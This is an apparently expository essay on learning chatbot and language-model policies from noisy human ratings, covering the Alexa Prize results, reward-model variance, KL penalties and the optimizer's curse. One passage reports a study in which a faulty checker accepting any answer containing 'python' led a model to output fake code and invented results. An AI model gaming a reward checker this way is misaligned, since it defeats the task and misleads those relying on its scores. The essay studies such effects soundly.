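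A model can still learn from noisy scores which replies people like. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) had more than 100,000 scored conversations from Alana, a rival that reached the 2017 final. They too gave every reply the score of its whole conversation, and they trained a network on the replies with clearly good or clearly bad scores. They tested it on pairs of replies, one that a user had praised with words such as "great, thank you" and one drawn at random from the data. The network ranked the praised reply higher 85% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since a random reply usually has nothing to do with the conversation, but the result suggests that users' scores are a usable signal when there are enough of them.

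### The argument about bias and variance

Serban and colleagues argue that the crowd-label policy has low variance because it learned from so many labels, but substantial bias because the labels don't reflect a user's satisfaction with a whole conversation. REINFORCE on raw scores has low bias because it directly optimises the score the team cares about, but high variance because the scores are few and noisy and each covers an entire conversation. Policies trained on the reward model have less bias, but the learned reward "has its own variance component", so these policies are "bound to have higher variance".

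There is good evidence that the crowd labels were biased. Crowdworkers overrated vague replies that would fit any conversation. Such replies become tiresome with repetition, which the crowdworkers didn't have to sit through. The team corrected some labels by hand, for example by lowering every 5 to a 4 for four components that mostly produce vague replies, but some bias probably remained. On held-out labels, the crowd-label policy's replies averaged 2.63, compared with 2.25 for a simple hand-written rule that used a question-answering service where it could and a template chatbot otherwise. Live users gave the crowd-label policy 2.80 and the rule 2.86.

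Users' scores are closer to the target, but they are also biased, and the reward model learns their biases. Serban and colleagues dropped every conversation without a score, and they call the resulting bias significant because the people who left without scoring were probably less satisfied. Shalyminov and colleagues report that users scored fewer than half of the conversations in 2017.

The team also labelled every reply with the user's score for the whole conversation. Suppose a user enjoys nine replies, but the tenth is so bad that she gives one star. The reward model is then trained on ten examples labelled 1. With enough conversations, the predicted scores of the nine good replies would recover, because those replies would also appear in conversations that ended well. But the model would still estimate how conversations with such a reply tended to end under the old policy, rather than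 how much the reply itself pleased users. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2018), a follow-up on the same policies, rightly compares the reward model to a critic.

The claim that the reward model raises variance is reasonable if the comparison is with crowd labels, since the team fitted the reward model to 3,255 noisy scores and the crowd-label network to 137,549 labels. The team gives no evidence that it raises variance compared with raw scores, and the opposite seems at least as likely. A model that accounts for 3% of the variation in raw scores makes predictions whose standard deviation is only about a sixth of the scores' own (the square root of 0.03 is 0.17). If a child gives one star for fun, REINFORCE on raw scores uses that star as the reward for every reply in the conversation, while the same star barely changes the reward model's 23 weights. But an error in those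 weights affects similar replies in every conversation, and further training on the same reward model does not average it out.

The argument also uses "variance" for two different things: mainly rating noise, which becomes gradient noise, when training on raw scores, and variance in the reward model when training on its predictions. Both contribute to policy variance, but finding out which contributes more would require training the policies repeatedly.

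### The first live test

From 29 July to 6 August 2017, the team assigned users at random to the five trained policies and the hand-written rule. They kept only each user's first score, which left about 200 users per policy. The table also gives the team's earlier estimates from recorded conversations.

| Policy | Live score (95% interval) | Estimated score | Estimated turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 | – | – |
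| Crowd labels | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 2.06 | 8.19 |
| Reward model | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 0.94 | 3.66 |
| REINFORCE on raw scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 2.45 | 10.08 |
| REINFORCE on the reward model | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 1.29 | 5.02 |
| Q-learning in a simulator | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.08 | 8.28 |

Retraining the crowd-label policy on the reward model changed the live score by −0.06, and using the reward model in place of raw scores in REINFORCE changed the score by −0.02. Each difference has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so the test could have missed a benefit or harm of a quarter of a point. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 would have required about 3,500 users per policy.

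Even with that many users, the REINFORCE comparison would not have isolated the reward model's effect, because the team divided raw scores by the number of turns but did not divide the reward model's predictions. This division gives a reply from a 5-turn conversation six times the reward of a reply from a 30-turn conversation with the same score.

The simulator-trained policy scored highest of the six, above the semi-final average of 2.92 for all teams but below the finalists' average of 3.31. Serban and colleagues report that its lead over the other policies is statistically significant, but they used a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement. Its lead over the hand-written rule would have been borderline in a two-tailed test, and the highest score among six policies tends to overstate how good that policy is.

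The version trained with REINFORCE on raw scores had the longest conversations, averaging 37.5 utterances, which the team reads as a sign of engagement. But length is weak evidence of satisfaction. Its correlation with users' scores was 0.11 in the data of Shalyminov and colleagues, and 0.095 in 2018 data from another entry, described in *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020).

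### Why the offline estimates mislead

Taken at face value, the estimated scores show that the two methods using the reward model did much worse than REINFORCE on raw scores, with 0.94 and 1.29 against 2.45. The team computed these estimates by multiplying the reward for each recorded reply by the ratio of the reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, as they had in training. Serban and colleagues warn that keeping only the current turn's ratio biases the estimates, and that they had trained REINFORCE on raw scores to maximise this same quantity.

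There are stronger reasons to distrust the numbers. The lowest score a user can give is 1, so an average of 0.94 would mean that nearly every user gave the minimum. (The average can fall slightly below 1 only because the team set some rewards to zero after negative remarks.) Live users gave the same policy an average of 2.74.

Dividing each estimated score by the estimated number of turns also gives about 0.25 for all five policies, so the two columns contain almost the same information. The estimated number of turns should barely differ between policies. Suppose the old policy chose reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10%, while the new policy does the reverse. The ratio is 1/9 for A and 9 for B, and over the old policy's choices it averages $0.9\times\tfrac19+0.1\times9=1$. The same holds at every turn as long as the old policy sometimes chose every reply, so the estimated number of turns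 should be near the average length of the recorded conversations for any policy. But if a small test set contains no B, the average ratio is 0.11 and both estimates are far too low. The reward-model policies probably have low figures because they preferred replies the old policy had rarely tried, so the figures are weak evidence of whether users liked those replies.

The reward model had another bad result in the simulator, where the policy from the second method earned an average of −0.73 per turn. That was close to the −0.87 for choosing replies at random and far below the crowd-label policy's −0.15. The simulator's rewards are predictions of crowdworkers' labels, so the low score mainly indicates that crowdworkers would have disliked this policy's replies, though in *The Bottleneck Simulator* Serban and colleagues take it as a sign that the reward model does not perform well. Live users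 scored the policy only 0.06 below the crowd-label policy. Either users cared much less than crowdworkers about whether each reply was appropriate, or 200 users were too few to show how much they cared.

### Two more live tests

The team ran two further tests, comparing only the simulator-trained policy and REINFORCE on raw scores. In the second test, from 6 to 15 August, REINFORCE scored 3.06 ± 0.12 and the simulator-trained policy 2.92 ± 0.12. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) gives about 600 scores per policy for this test. In the third, from 15 to 21 August, with about 300 scores per policy, the simulator-trained policy scored 3.06 ± 0.17 and REINFORCE 3.03 ± 0.18. Neither difference is statistically significant. When all three tests are pooled, with more weight on the more precise ones, the two policies are level to within about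 0.13 points.

Serban and colleagues suggest that the users had changed. The school holidays were ending, so fewer users were probably children, and more had already tried rival chatbots. The simulator-trained policy chose riskier replies, such as newspaper readers' comments and search results, which adults with higher expectations might forgive less easily. This is plausible, but nobody tested it, and a lucky first result would also explain much of the pattern.

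The later tests make it harder to argue that the simulator gave a better trade-off between bias and variance, since REINFORCE on raw scores did just as well. The team didn't retest either policy trained with the reward model of users' scores, so the later tests add no evidence about that model.

### The variance nobody measured

For each method, the team tried many settings in training and live-tested only the policy that did best on held-out data. The margin of ±0.2 covers how much that policy's average score might change with a different 200 users, but not how much it might change if the team had trained the policy on a different few thousand conversations. If retraining typically moved a policy's true score by 0.1 points, two equally good methods would typically differ by about 0.14 points because of chance in training alone. That is more than the gap between any two of the five policies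 other than the simulator-trained one.

Serban and colleagues publish many standard deviations, but all of them describe policies that have already been trained, so none measures how much the results would vary if a policy were trained again. The standard deviation of the crowdworkers' labels for the replies each policy chose was 1.34 for the crowd-label policy and 1.37 for the simulator-trained one. The team interprets these figures as each policy's appetite for risk, though their 90% intervals overlap. The standard deviations in the simulator describe differences between 500 simulated conversations. Those from the first live test, between 1.28 and 1.71, describe differences between users whose conversations had similar lengths.

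The team fit the reward model five times. The differences between the five predictions for the same reply would have given a rough estimate of reward-model variance, probably too low because the fits shared most of their data. The team averaged the predictions and did not report how far apart they were. To measure policy variance, they would have had to retrain each policy several times on fresh conversations and test every version on users. They could barely find enough users to test one.

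## Why an unbiased reward model still adds variance

If an unbiased reward model were refit many times, its average score for each reply would be right, but the policy trains on only one fit. Generating more rollouts doesn't change that fit's errors. The law of total variance separates the variance from that fit's errors from the variance due to sampling rollouts.

### Splitting the variance of an update

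With $n$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for one prompt, REINFORCE estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat r(y_i)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i).$$

Both the rollouts and $\hat r$ are random here, since $\hat r$ depends on the ratings the developer happened to collect. The law of total variance splits the variance accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat g\mid\hat r)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g\mid\hat r]\big).$$

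$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g\mid\hat r)$ is the gradient noise for one fixed reward model. The rollouts are independent, so it equals $V(\hat r)/n$, where $V(\hat r)$ is the variance of a single rollout's contribution.

$\mathbb{E}[\hat g\mid\hat r]$ is the update that infinitely many rollouts would give. Write $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r^*(y)$ for the reward model's error on reply $y$, and $g^*$ for the gradient of the true reward. Then

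$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g\mid\hat r]=g^*+\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,e(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The baseline cancels, and $n$ does not appear. If the reward model is unbiased, $e(y)$ averages to zero over refits, so the average update is correct. In any one fit, though, the sum is generally not zero, and its variance is the reward model's contribution to $\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)$. Generating millions of rollouts removes almost all of the sampling noise in the gradient but does not reduce this contribution. Reducing it requires more ratings or a better way of fitting the model.

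(One can condition on other things too. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) conditions on the policy's next action, which separates the variance in returns that comes from that choice from the variance that comes from everything afterwards.)

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Training in Imagination* that if every reward carries fresh noise with mean zero, REINFORCE stays unbiased, and the bound on the extra variance is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts. They also prove that if the reward has a fixed error, the update's expected squared error generally includes a part that more rollouts cannot remove. They call this part bias because it is constant for a given reward model. Across all the reward models the developer could have fitted, however, the error changes with the ratings, and if it averages to zero over those models, it is variance.

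### An example with two replies

Suppose the refund reply, A, has a true mean rating of 3.6 and the apology, B, has 3.4. Individual ratings of each reply have a standard deviation of 1.4, similar to the spread of users' scores in the Alexa Prize. The developer collects 100 ratings of each reply and uses the two averages as the reward model. Assume the ratings measure satisfaction without bias, so the averages are unbiased too.

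The policy gives replies A and B half the time each, and its only parameter, $\theta$, is the log-odds of A against B. A small increase in $\theta$ raises the probability of A by $\pi(A)\pi(B)=0.25$ times the increase. The true gradient is therefore $0.25\times(3.6-3.4)=0.05$.

Each average rating has a standard error of $1.4/\sqrt{100}=0.14$, so the estimated gap between the replies has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.14^2+0.14^2}=0.198$, almost as large as the gap itself. The gradient multiplies this error by 0.25, so even with unlimited rollouts the update has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.0495.

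About 16% of reward models fitted this way would score B above A. Without a KL penalty, long enough training on one of them would make the chatbot give B nearly every time. Satisfaction would end up near 3.6 in 84% of complete training runs and near 3.4 in the other 16%, a standard deviation of 0.07 between runs that comes entirely from the ratings.

### Using the ratings directly

The developer could instead skip the reward model. The policy generates 200 rollouts, a person rates each one, and the rating minus a baseline of 3.5 is the advantage. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so each rollout contributes 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.5\times1.4=0.7$. The mean of 200 contributions has a standard deviation of $0.7/\sqrt{200}=0.0495$.

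This is the same error as before, so the reward model here adds no noise beyond that of its ratings. Timor and colleagues' bound on the effect of fresh noise is exact here, giving $1.96\times0.25/200=0.00245$, whose square root is 0.0495. The two methods' errors differ as the policy generates more rollouts. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated gradient; the true gradient is 0.05.

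| Rollouts | Model of 200 ratings, no baseline | Model of 200 ratings, baseline 3.5 | Fresh rating for every rollout, baseline 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.070 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.133 | 0.0496 | 0.0495 |
| 20,000 | 0.051 | 0.0495 | 0.0050 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0495 | 0.0495 | 0.0005 |

With a baseline, the error under the reward model falls to 0.0495 much sooner, but never below it. Fresh ratings keep reducing the error, but they require one rating per rollout. A reward model fitted to 20,000 ratings would also have an error of about 0.005. The reward model's error stops falling because it repeats the same draw of rating noise at every step, not because it wastes ratings.

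Suppose training consists of 100 small steps of 200 rollouts each. With fresh ratings, one step may push the chatbot too far towards A and the next too far towards B, so the error in the average update over 100 steps is a tenth of the error in a single step. With a fixed reward model that underrates A, every step pushes too weakly towards A, or pushes towards B. The size of this error varies with $\pi(A)\pi(B)$, but it always favours B.

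The team that built the 2017 Alexa chatbot applied REINFORCE to raw scores from a fixed set of recorded conversations, so the noise in those scores was fixed too. Reusing old ratings is not equivalent to collecting new ones.

The distinction also affects how to spend money on ratings. Timor and colleagues consider a developer who can pay more for each rating to make it less noisy. If some noise remains at any price, the best choice under their formula is to buy the cheapest ratings and use them on as many rollouts as possible. That makes sense if the noise is independent across rollouts. But if the cheap ratings are used to train one reward model that scores all the rollouts, extra rollouts won't average out its errors.

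### Experiments with fresh and fixed errors

Tasks that a program can check are convenient for testing this, because researchers can add errors to a correct checker and still know the true reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a language model with GRPO on 374 short programming problems. Each time a problem came up, they inverted the test results for its whole group of rollouts with probability $p$. This reverses the sign of every advantage, so the expected update is $1-2p$ times the correct one, or 60% of it at $p=0.2$. At that rate, the trained model scored within one point of the 89.0% it reached with a correct checker, though the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At $p=0.4$, performance dropped substantially.

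*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts this pattern. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If errors are random and $J$ is positive, training approaches the same end point as it would with an error-free checker, but at a speed proportional to $J$. If a quarter of all verdicts are inverted, $J$ is 0.5 and training takes about twice as many steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, adds that random errors lower final accuracy when the number of steps is limited or there is a KL penalty. Noise shrinks the average reward signal but not the penalty, so a $J$ of 0.5 has roughly the same effect as doubling the penalty coefficient $\beta$.

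Fixed errors can do much more damage than random noise. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals. Moderate random noise delayed learning but barely changed the final result. Then they made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the checker instead always rejected correct answers in one format, training only slowed down, because the model could switch to another format.

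A fixed error is therefore most dangerous when it overrates something the policy can learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues chose an extreme error for these experiments, giving full reward for a wrong answer. Chance errors in a reward model fitted to many ratings will usually be smaller, and they differ from one fit to the next.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is closer to the situation with human ratings, because its errors are wrong answers in the training data. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30%. But Gupta and Joshi point out that the model itself had given these wrong answers. The results therefore combine the effect of repeating an error with the effect of rewarding mistakes the model already tends to make.

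### Pooling similar replies

In the two-reply example, the reward model learns about each reply only from that reply's own ratings, so it doesn't reduce variance. Real reward models must also learn from ratings of similar replies, because a chatbot constantly writes replies that nobody has rated.

Suppose the refund reply comes in ten wordings with ten ratings each. Scoring each wording by its own average gives a standard error of $1.4/\sqrt{10}=0.44$. Giving all ten the overall average reduces this to 0.14. But if one wording is really 0.3 points worse than the average, its pooled score is biased by 0.3. The expected squared error for that wording is 0.196 with separate averages and $0.020+0.090=0.110$ with pooling, so pooling is better. With 1,000 ratings per wording, the expected squared errors are 0.002 with separate averages and 0.090 with pooling, so separate averages are far better.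 The pooled model also gives every wording the same score, so the policy would have no reason to prefer one to another, however many ratings the developer collected.

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared training a translation system directly on human ratings with training it on a reward model fitted to the same ratings. Sixteen people rated 800 machine translations from German to English on a five-point scale. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 27.0 at the start, 27.5 after training directly on the ratings, and 28.1 after training on the reward model instead.

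When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the human ratings with automatic scores computed from reference translations, the results were almost the same, 27.5 and 28.2. This suggests that noise in the ratings, which they had already averaged across raters, was not the main obstacle. The direct method could learn only from the 800 rated translations, whereas the reward model could score new ones. To prevent overfitting, they also trained the reward model on 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, so the gain of 0.6 can't be credited entirely to better use of the human ratings.

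A reward model can also help when the ratings come from a different policy. Suppose 180 of 200 recorded replies are A and 20 are B, and the developer wants to estimate average satisfaction under a new policy that gives B 90% of the time. A reward model that averages the ratings of each reply and combines the averages in the new proportions gives a standard error of 0.28. Weighting the raw ratings by probability ratios, as the Alexa team did, gives 0.70. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) studied both estimators and found the weighted one more sensitive to large ratios. In this example, though, subtracting a baseline of 3.5 from each rating before weighting, and adding it back afterwards, also reduces the standard error to 0.28.

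### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution for training with a KL penalty gives the gap between two replies' scores in terms of the policy:

$$\hat r(x,A)-\hat r(x,B)=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right).$$

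The unknown $Z(x)$ drops out of the gap because it is the same for both replies. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Liu and colleagues note that this makes DPO much simpler to implement. Noise in the comparisons still affects DPO because it also learns from one fixed dataset. With two replies and no restrictions on the scores or the policy, DPO gives the same policy as fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model and applying the exact solution.

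The methods differ when the models are restricted or data is limited, and *DDO-RM* (2026) describes when each can be preferable. Fitting a reward model first can help when the reward is simpler to learn than the best policy. For instance, people might just want a reply to state the refund deadline, and it is easier to recognise a reply that does this than to write one well. Training the policy directly may work better if no reward model of the chosen type can represent what people want. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) supports this kind of split with theory and experiments, although the experiments used only small language models.

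### Filtering noise from rewards that keep arriving

The Alexa chatbot's developers argued that a learned reward adds variance. A year later, *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the reward to reduce variance. The paper studied systems that receive a noisy reward at every step, such as a robot with an unreliable sensor. A neural network learned to predict the reward from these noisy values, and its predictions then replaced the noisy values in training.

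When a network isn't needed, averaging $N$ independent rewards for the same situation and action gives an unbiased estimate with $1/N$ the variance of a single reward.

They tested the idea on four simulated robot tasks with PPO, training for a million steps with ten random seeds per setting. They compared it with the better of two baselines, plain PPO and a version whose critic also learned to predict the reward. The table gives the average gain as a percentage of the baseline's lead over random behaviour. The noise level is the standard deviation for Gaussian noise and, for uniform noise, the probability of replacing the reward with a random number between −1 and 1.

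| Noise level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −8% | +29% | +74% | +90% | +176% |
| Uniform noise | −8% | +84% | +98% | +184% | +557% |

The largest figures overstate the typical benefit. The 557% average combines a gain of 2,044% on one task with an average gain of 62% on the other three. Still, the predictions helped in every task at every nonzero level of both kinds of noise. The variance of the critic's training targets fell by an average of 59.7% with Gaussian noise and 76.7% with uniform noise. Results were weaker when the researchers randomly replaced rewards with zero. The average change was between −5% and +4% when they replaced 60–80% of rewards, but the average gain reached 59% when they replaced 90% and 105% when they replaced 95%. On Atari games, with three seeds per setting, the method lost 9% on average without noise and gained between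 13% and 685% with Gaussian noise.

When there was no noise to remove, the network's predictions only added error and made performance worse in all four robot tasks.

The Alexa team and Romoff et al. make different comparisons, so both claims can be true. Romoff et al. compare one noisy reward with an estimate based on many. The two-reply example shows the same effect. With a single rollout, the reward model gives an update with a standard deviation of 0.07, against 0.70 for a raw rating. The algebra in Romoff et al. covers a single update, so it leaves out the errors that successive updates share when they use the same estimate. Those errors matter less in their experiments, because the network keeps learning from new rewards at every step. A chatbot's rollouts normally have no human ratings, so its reward model can't improve in this way.

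The Alexa team's claim is most plausible as a comparison with the crowdworkers' labels, which are far more numerous. Neither comparison holds the ratings fixed, whereas the two-reply example uses 200 ratings either way.

### Seeds, stopping and raters

The reward model in the two-reply example is a pair of averages, so the ratings completely determine it. A neural reward model also depends on its random seed, which typically sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed when fine-tuning language models, and the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show. The experiment did not involve reward models, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

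Suppose changing the seed moves the estimated gap between A and B with a standard deviation of 0.15. Combining this with the 0.198 from the ratings gives a total of $\sqrt{0.198^2+0.15^2}=0.25$. Averaging the scores of five models trained with different seeds but the same ratings reduces the total to 0.21. More seeds bring it closer to 0.198 but never below that.

Early stopping adds variance in a similar way. Developers often stop fitting a reward model when its predictions on held-out ratings no longer improve. A different held-out sample may lead them to stop earlier or later, which changes the model's scores.

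The choice of raters matters because ratings from the same person are not independent. If ten raters supply all the ratings, and their personal preferences for A over B vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated gap between A and B can't fall below $0.5/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.16$, however many ratings each person gives.

Selecting the most consistent raters does not always improve the reward model. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the 8 most consistent of their 16 raters, agreement between raters rose from 0.28 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the reward model's rank correlation with an automatic measure of translation quality rose only from 0.22 to 0.23, and the final BLEU score stayed at 28.1. For raters who compared pairs of translations, a similar selection improved agreement but slightly lowered the correlation. Selecting consistent raters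 also adds bias if their tastes differ from those of the people the system will serve.

### What "unbiased" requires

For the reward model to be unbiased in the sense that the derivation needs, its average score over all datasets and seeds must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y)]=r^*(x,y)+c(x)$$

for every reply $y$ that the policy might give. (The constant $c(x)$ is harmless here, as it was for comparisons.) The ratings themselves must then measure satisfaction without bias, which distorted scales and silent users can prevent. The model also needs the right inputs. In some of the robot tasks that Romoff and colleagues used, the reward includes a penalty for using the motors too hard, and a model that sees only the robot's situation and not its action may be unable to learn that penalty.

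Even with perfect ratings and inputs, the usual methods of reducing variance introduce bias. One common method pulls scores towards the average when there are few ratings. Suppose the developer adds 16 imaginary ratings of 3.5 to each reply's real ones. Reply A, with 100 ratings and a true mean of 3.6, then scores 3.59 on average. Reply C is better, with a true mean of 3.8, but it has only four ratings and scores 3.56 on average. The imaginary ratings reduce the standard deviation of C's score from 0.70 to 0.14, but they also put its average score below A's. For replies that nobody has rated, the score depends entirely on how the model generalises from other replies, and its errors there may not average to zero.

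Errors that cancel across replies can still bias the gradient. If the model scores A 0.1 too low on average and B 0.1 too high, its average error under the 50/50 policy is zero. But both replies then score 3.5 on average, so the expected gradient is zero instead of 0.05, and training doesn't systematically favor the better reply.

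## How a policy optimiser passes on and enlarges reward error

Errors in the reward model reach users through the trained policy. When training uses a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ and reaches its optimum, that policy is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. A smaller $\beta$ enlarges errors along with the rest of the score, so the same reward model can do little harm at one value of $\beta$ and a lot at another.

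The refund reply, A, has a true mean rating of 3.6, and the apology, B, has one of 3.4. The reward model estimates this gap of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.198. If the reference policy gives each reply half the time, the trained policy gives A with probability $\sigma(\text{estimated gap}/\beta)$.

| $\beta$ | Probability of A, correct gap | Gap one standard error too small | Gap one standard error too large | Mean satisfaction over refits | Standard deviation between refits |
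|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.501 | 0.598 | 3.510 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.505 | 0.982 | 3.555 | 0.049 |
| 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 1.000 | 3.568 | 0.066 |

About 16% of fits favour B at every $\beta$, but at $\beta=1$ they favour it only slightly, so the stronger penalty makes training runs more alike. It also removes most of the benefit. Satisfaction without training is 3.5, and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 cuts both the average gain over that baseline and the standard deviation roughly fivefold.

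The penalty is more valuable when the reference policy is already good. Suppose that policy gives A 90% of the time. Training without a penalty still ends at B in 16% of fits, so A's average share falls to 84%, and the chatbot gets worse on average even though the reward model is unbiased. With $\beta=0.1$, A's average share rises to about 94%, because the reference policy's high probability of A outweighs all but the largest errors.

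### What an error costs

Let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the ideal policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the one under the reward model, both with the same $\beta$. For any policy $\pi$, the KL-penalised objective under the true reward equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$. The first term is the same for all policies, so the shortfall of $\hat\pi$ is exactly

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

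*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves this identity as a special case of a 2022 result by O'Donoghue.

Write $\varepsilon=\hat r-r^*$ for the error. Then $\hat\pi$ is proportional to $\pi^*_\beta\exp(\varepsilon/\beta)$. Let $K(t)=\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[e^{t\varepsilon}]$ and $t=1/\beta$. Substituting $\hat\pi$ into the definition of the KL divergence gives $tK'(t)-K(t)$. For small errors $K(t)\approx t\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]+\tfrac12t^2\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$, so the terms in $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]$ cancel and leave $\tfrac12t^2\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$. Multiplying by $\beta$,

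$$\text{shortfall}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}{2\beta}.$$

The variance here is across the replies to one prompt, within a single fitted reward model. If the model scores every reply to a prompt 0.6 too high, its squared error is 0.36 but it causes no shortfall, because a shared error cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, like the constant $c(x)$ in a model fitted to comparisons. (*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves the same for tasks with several steps, if the shift in the total reward depends only on the starting situation.) If the model instead scores half the replies 0.6 too high and the other half 0.6 too low, its squared error is still 0.36, but at $\beta=1$ the formula gives a shortfall of 0.18, compared with an exact figure of 0.15.

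Bias and reward-model variance both contribute to $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$. Averaged over refits, it equals the variance of the bias across replies plus the average variance of the chance errors.

Doubling the number of ratings typically halves the variance of the chance errors. Because the formula squares the errors, this also halves their contribution to the shortfall. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a small enough target shortfall, the number of ratings needed is proportional to one over the target. Earlier analyses, which did not use the penalty's effect on the policy, put the number proportional to one over the target's square, so halving the shortfall required four times as many ratings. The paper also proves that no method can do better than its rate in general.

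Their result assumes that some reward model of the chosen type matches the true reward exactly, which rules out persistent bias. It also assumes a limit on how much larger the squared error on any one reply can be than the average over the reference policy's replies. They need this limit because the first ratings come from the reference policy's replies, while the variance in their exact version of the formula is over the replies of a policy somewhere between $\pi^*_\beta$ and $\hat\pi$. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary replies but badly wrong on a rare kind can exceed any modest limit.

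The approximation also fails when errors are large compared with $\beta$. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the largest and smallest errors in a situation differ by at most $\beta$, the loss there is at most $\tfrac{3}{4\beta}$ times their variance under the trained policy. In the two-reply example, an error of one standard error at $\beta=1$ is well within this limit. The formula gives a shortfall of 0.0049, and the exact figure is within 0.0001 of that whether the model overstates or understates the gap. At $\beta=0.1$ the error is about twice $\beta$. The formula gives 0.021, but the true shortfall is 0.042 if the model understates the gap and only 0.007 if it overstates it, because the policy should already give A 88% of the time and so can't give it much more often than it should.

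At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, an error of 0.1 points is five times too large for the approximation. A cruder guarantee covers errors this large. The shortfall never exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest errors.

### Why errors that average to zero still disappoint

Without a penalty, the policy in the two-reply example gives whichever reply scored higher. Over many refits, the winner's score averages 3.62, while people's true satisfaction with it averages 3.57. The average score is higher than the true value of the better reply, although neither reply's score is biased. This happens because a reply is more likely to win in the fits that overrate it. In the 16% of fits where B wins, it scores an average of 0.10 points above A, although people like it 0.2 points less.

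Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it holds whenever someone picks the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. So its error, estimate minus true value, is at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

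If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate overstates its option's true value by an average of 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for 16. The overstatement grows slowly after that, reaching about 4.9 for a million. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are one unit apart. The overstatement is smaller there because the highest estimate often belongs to the option that is actually best. They first gave it as 0.22 but corrected it to 0.54 in 2007. That is still well over half of the 0.85 for three equal options, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

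The overstatement is smaller when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. For 16 equally good replies, a correlation of 0.75 between their errors reduces the overstatement from 1.77 to 0.88, because the shared part of the error moves every score together and doesn't affect which reply wins. Reward models probably have a good deal of shared error, since a model that overrates one polite reply is likely to overrate the others.

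*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how optimising a policy against a fitted model of the objective can systematically exploit the model's errors, even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. The paper traces this idea to 1971 work on the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize, and to a 1984 paper by Harrison and March on disappointment after managers' decisions.

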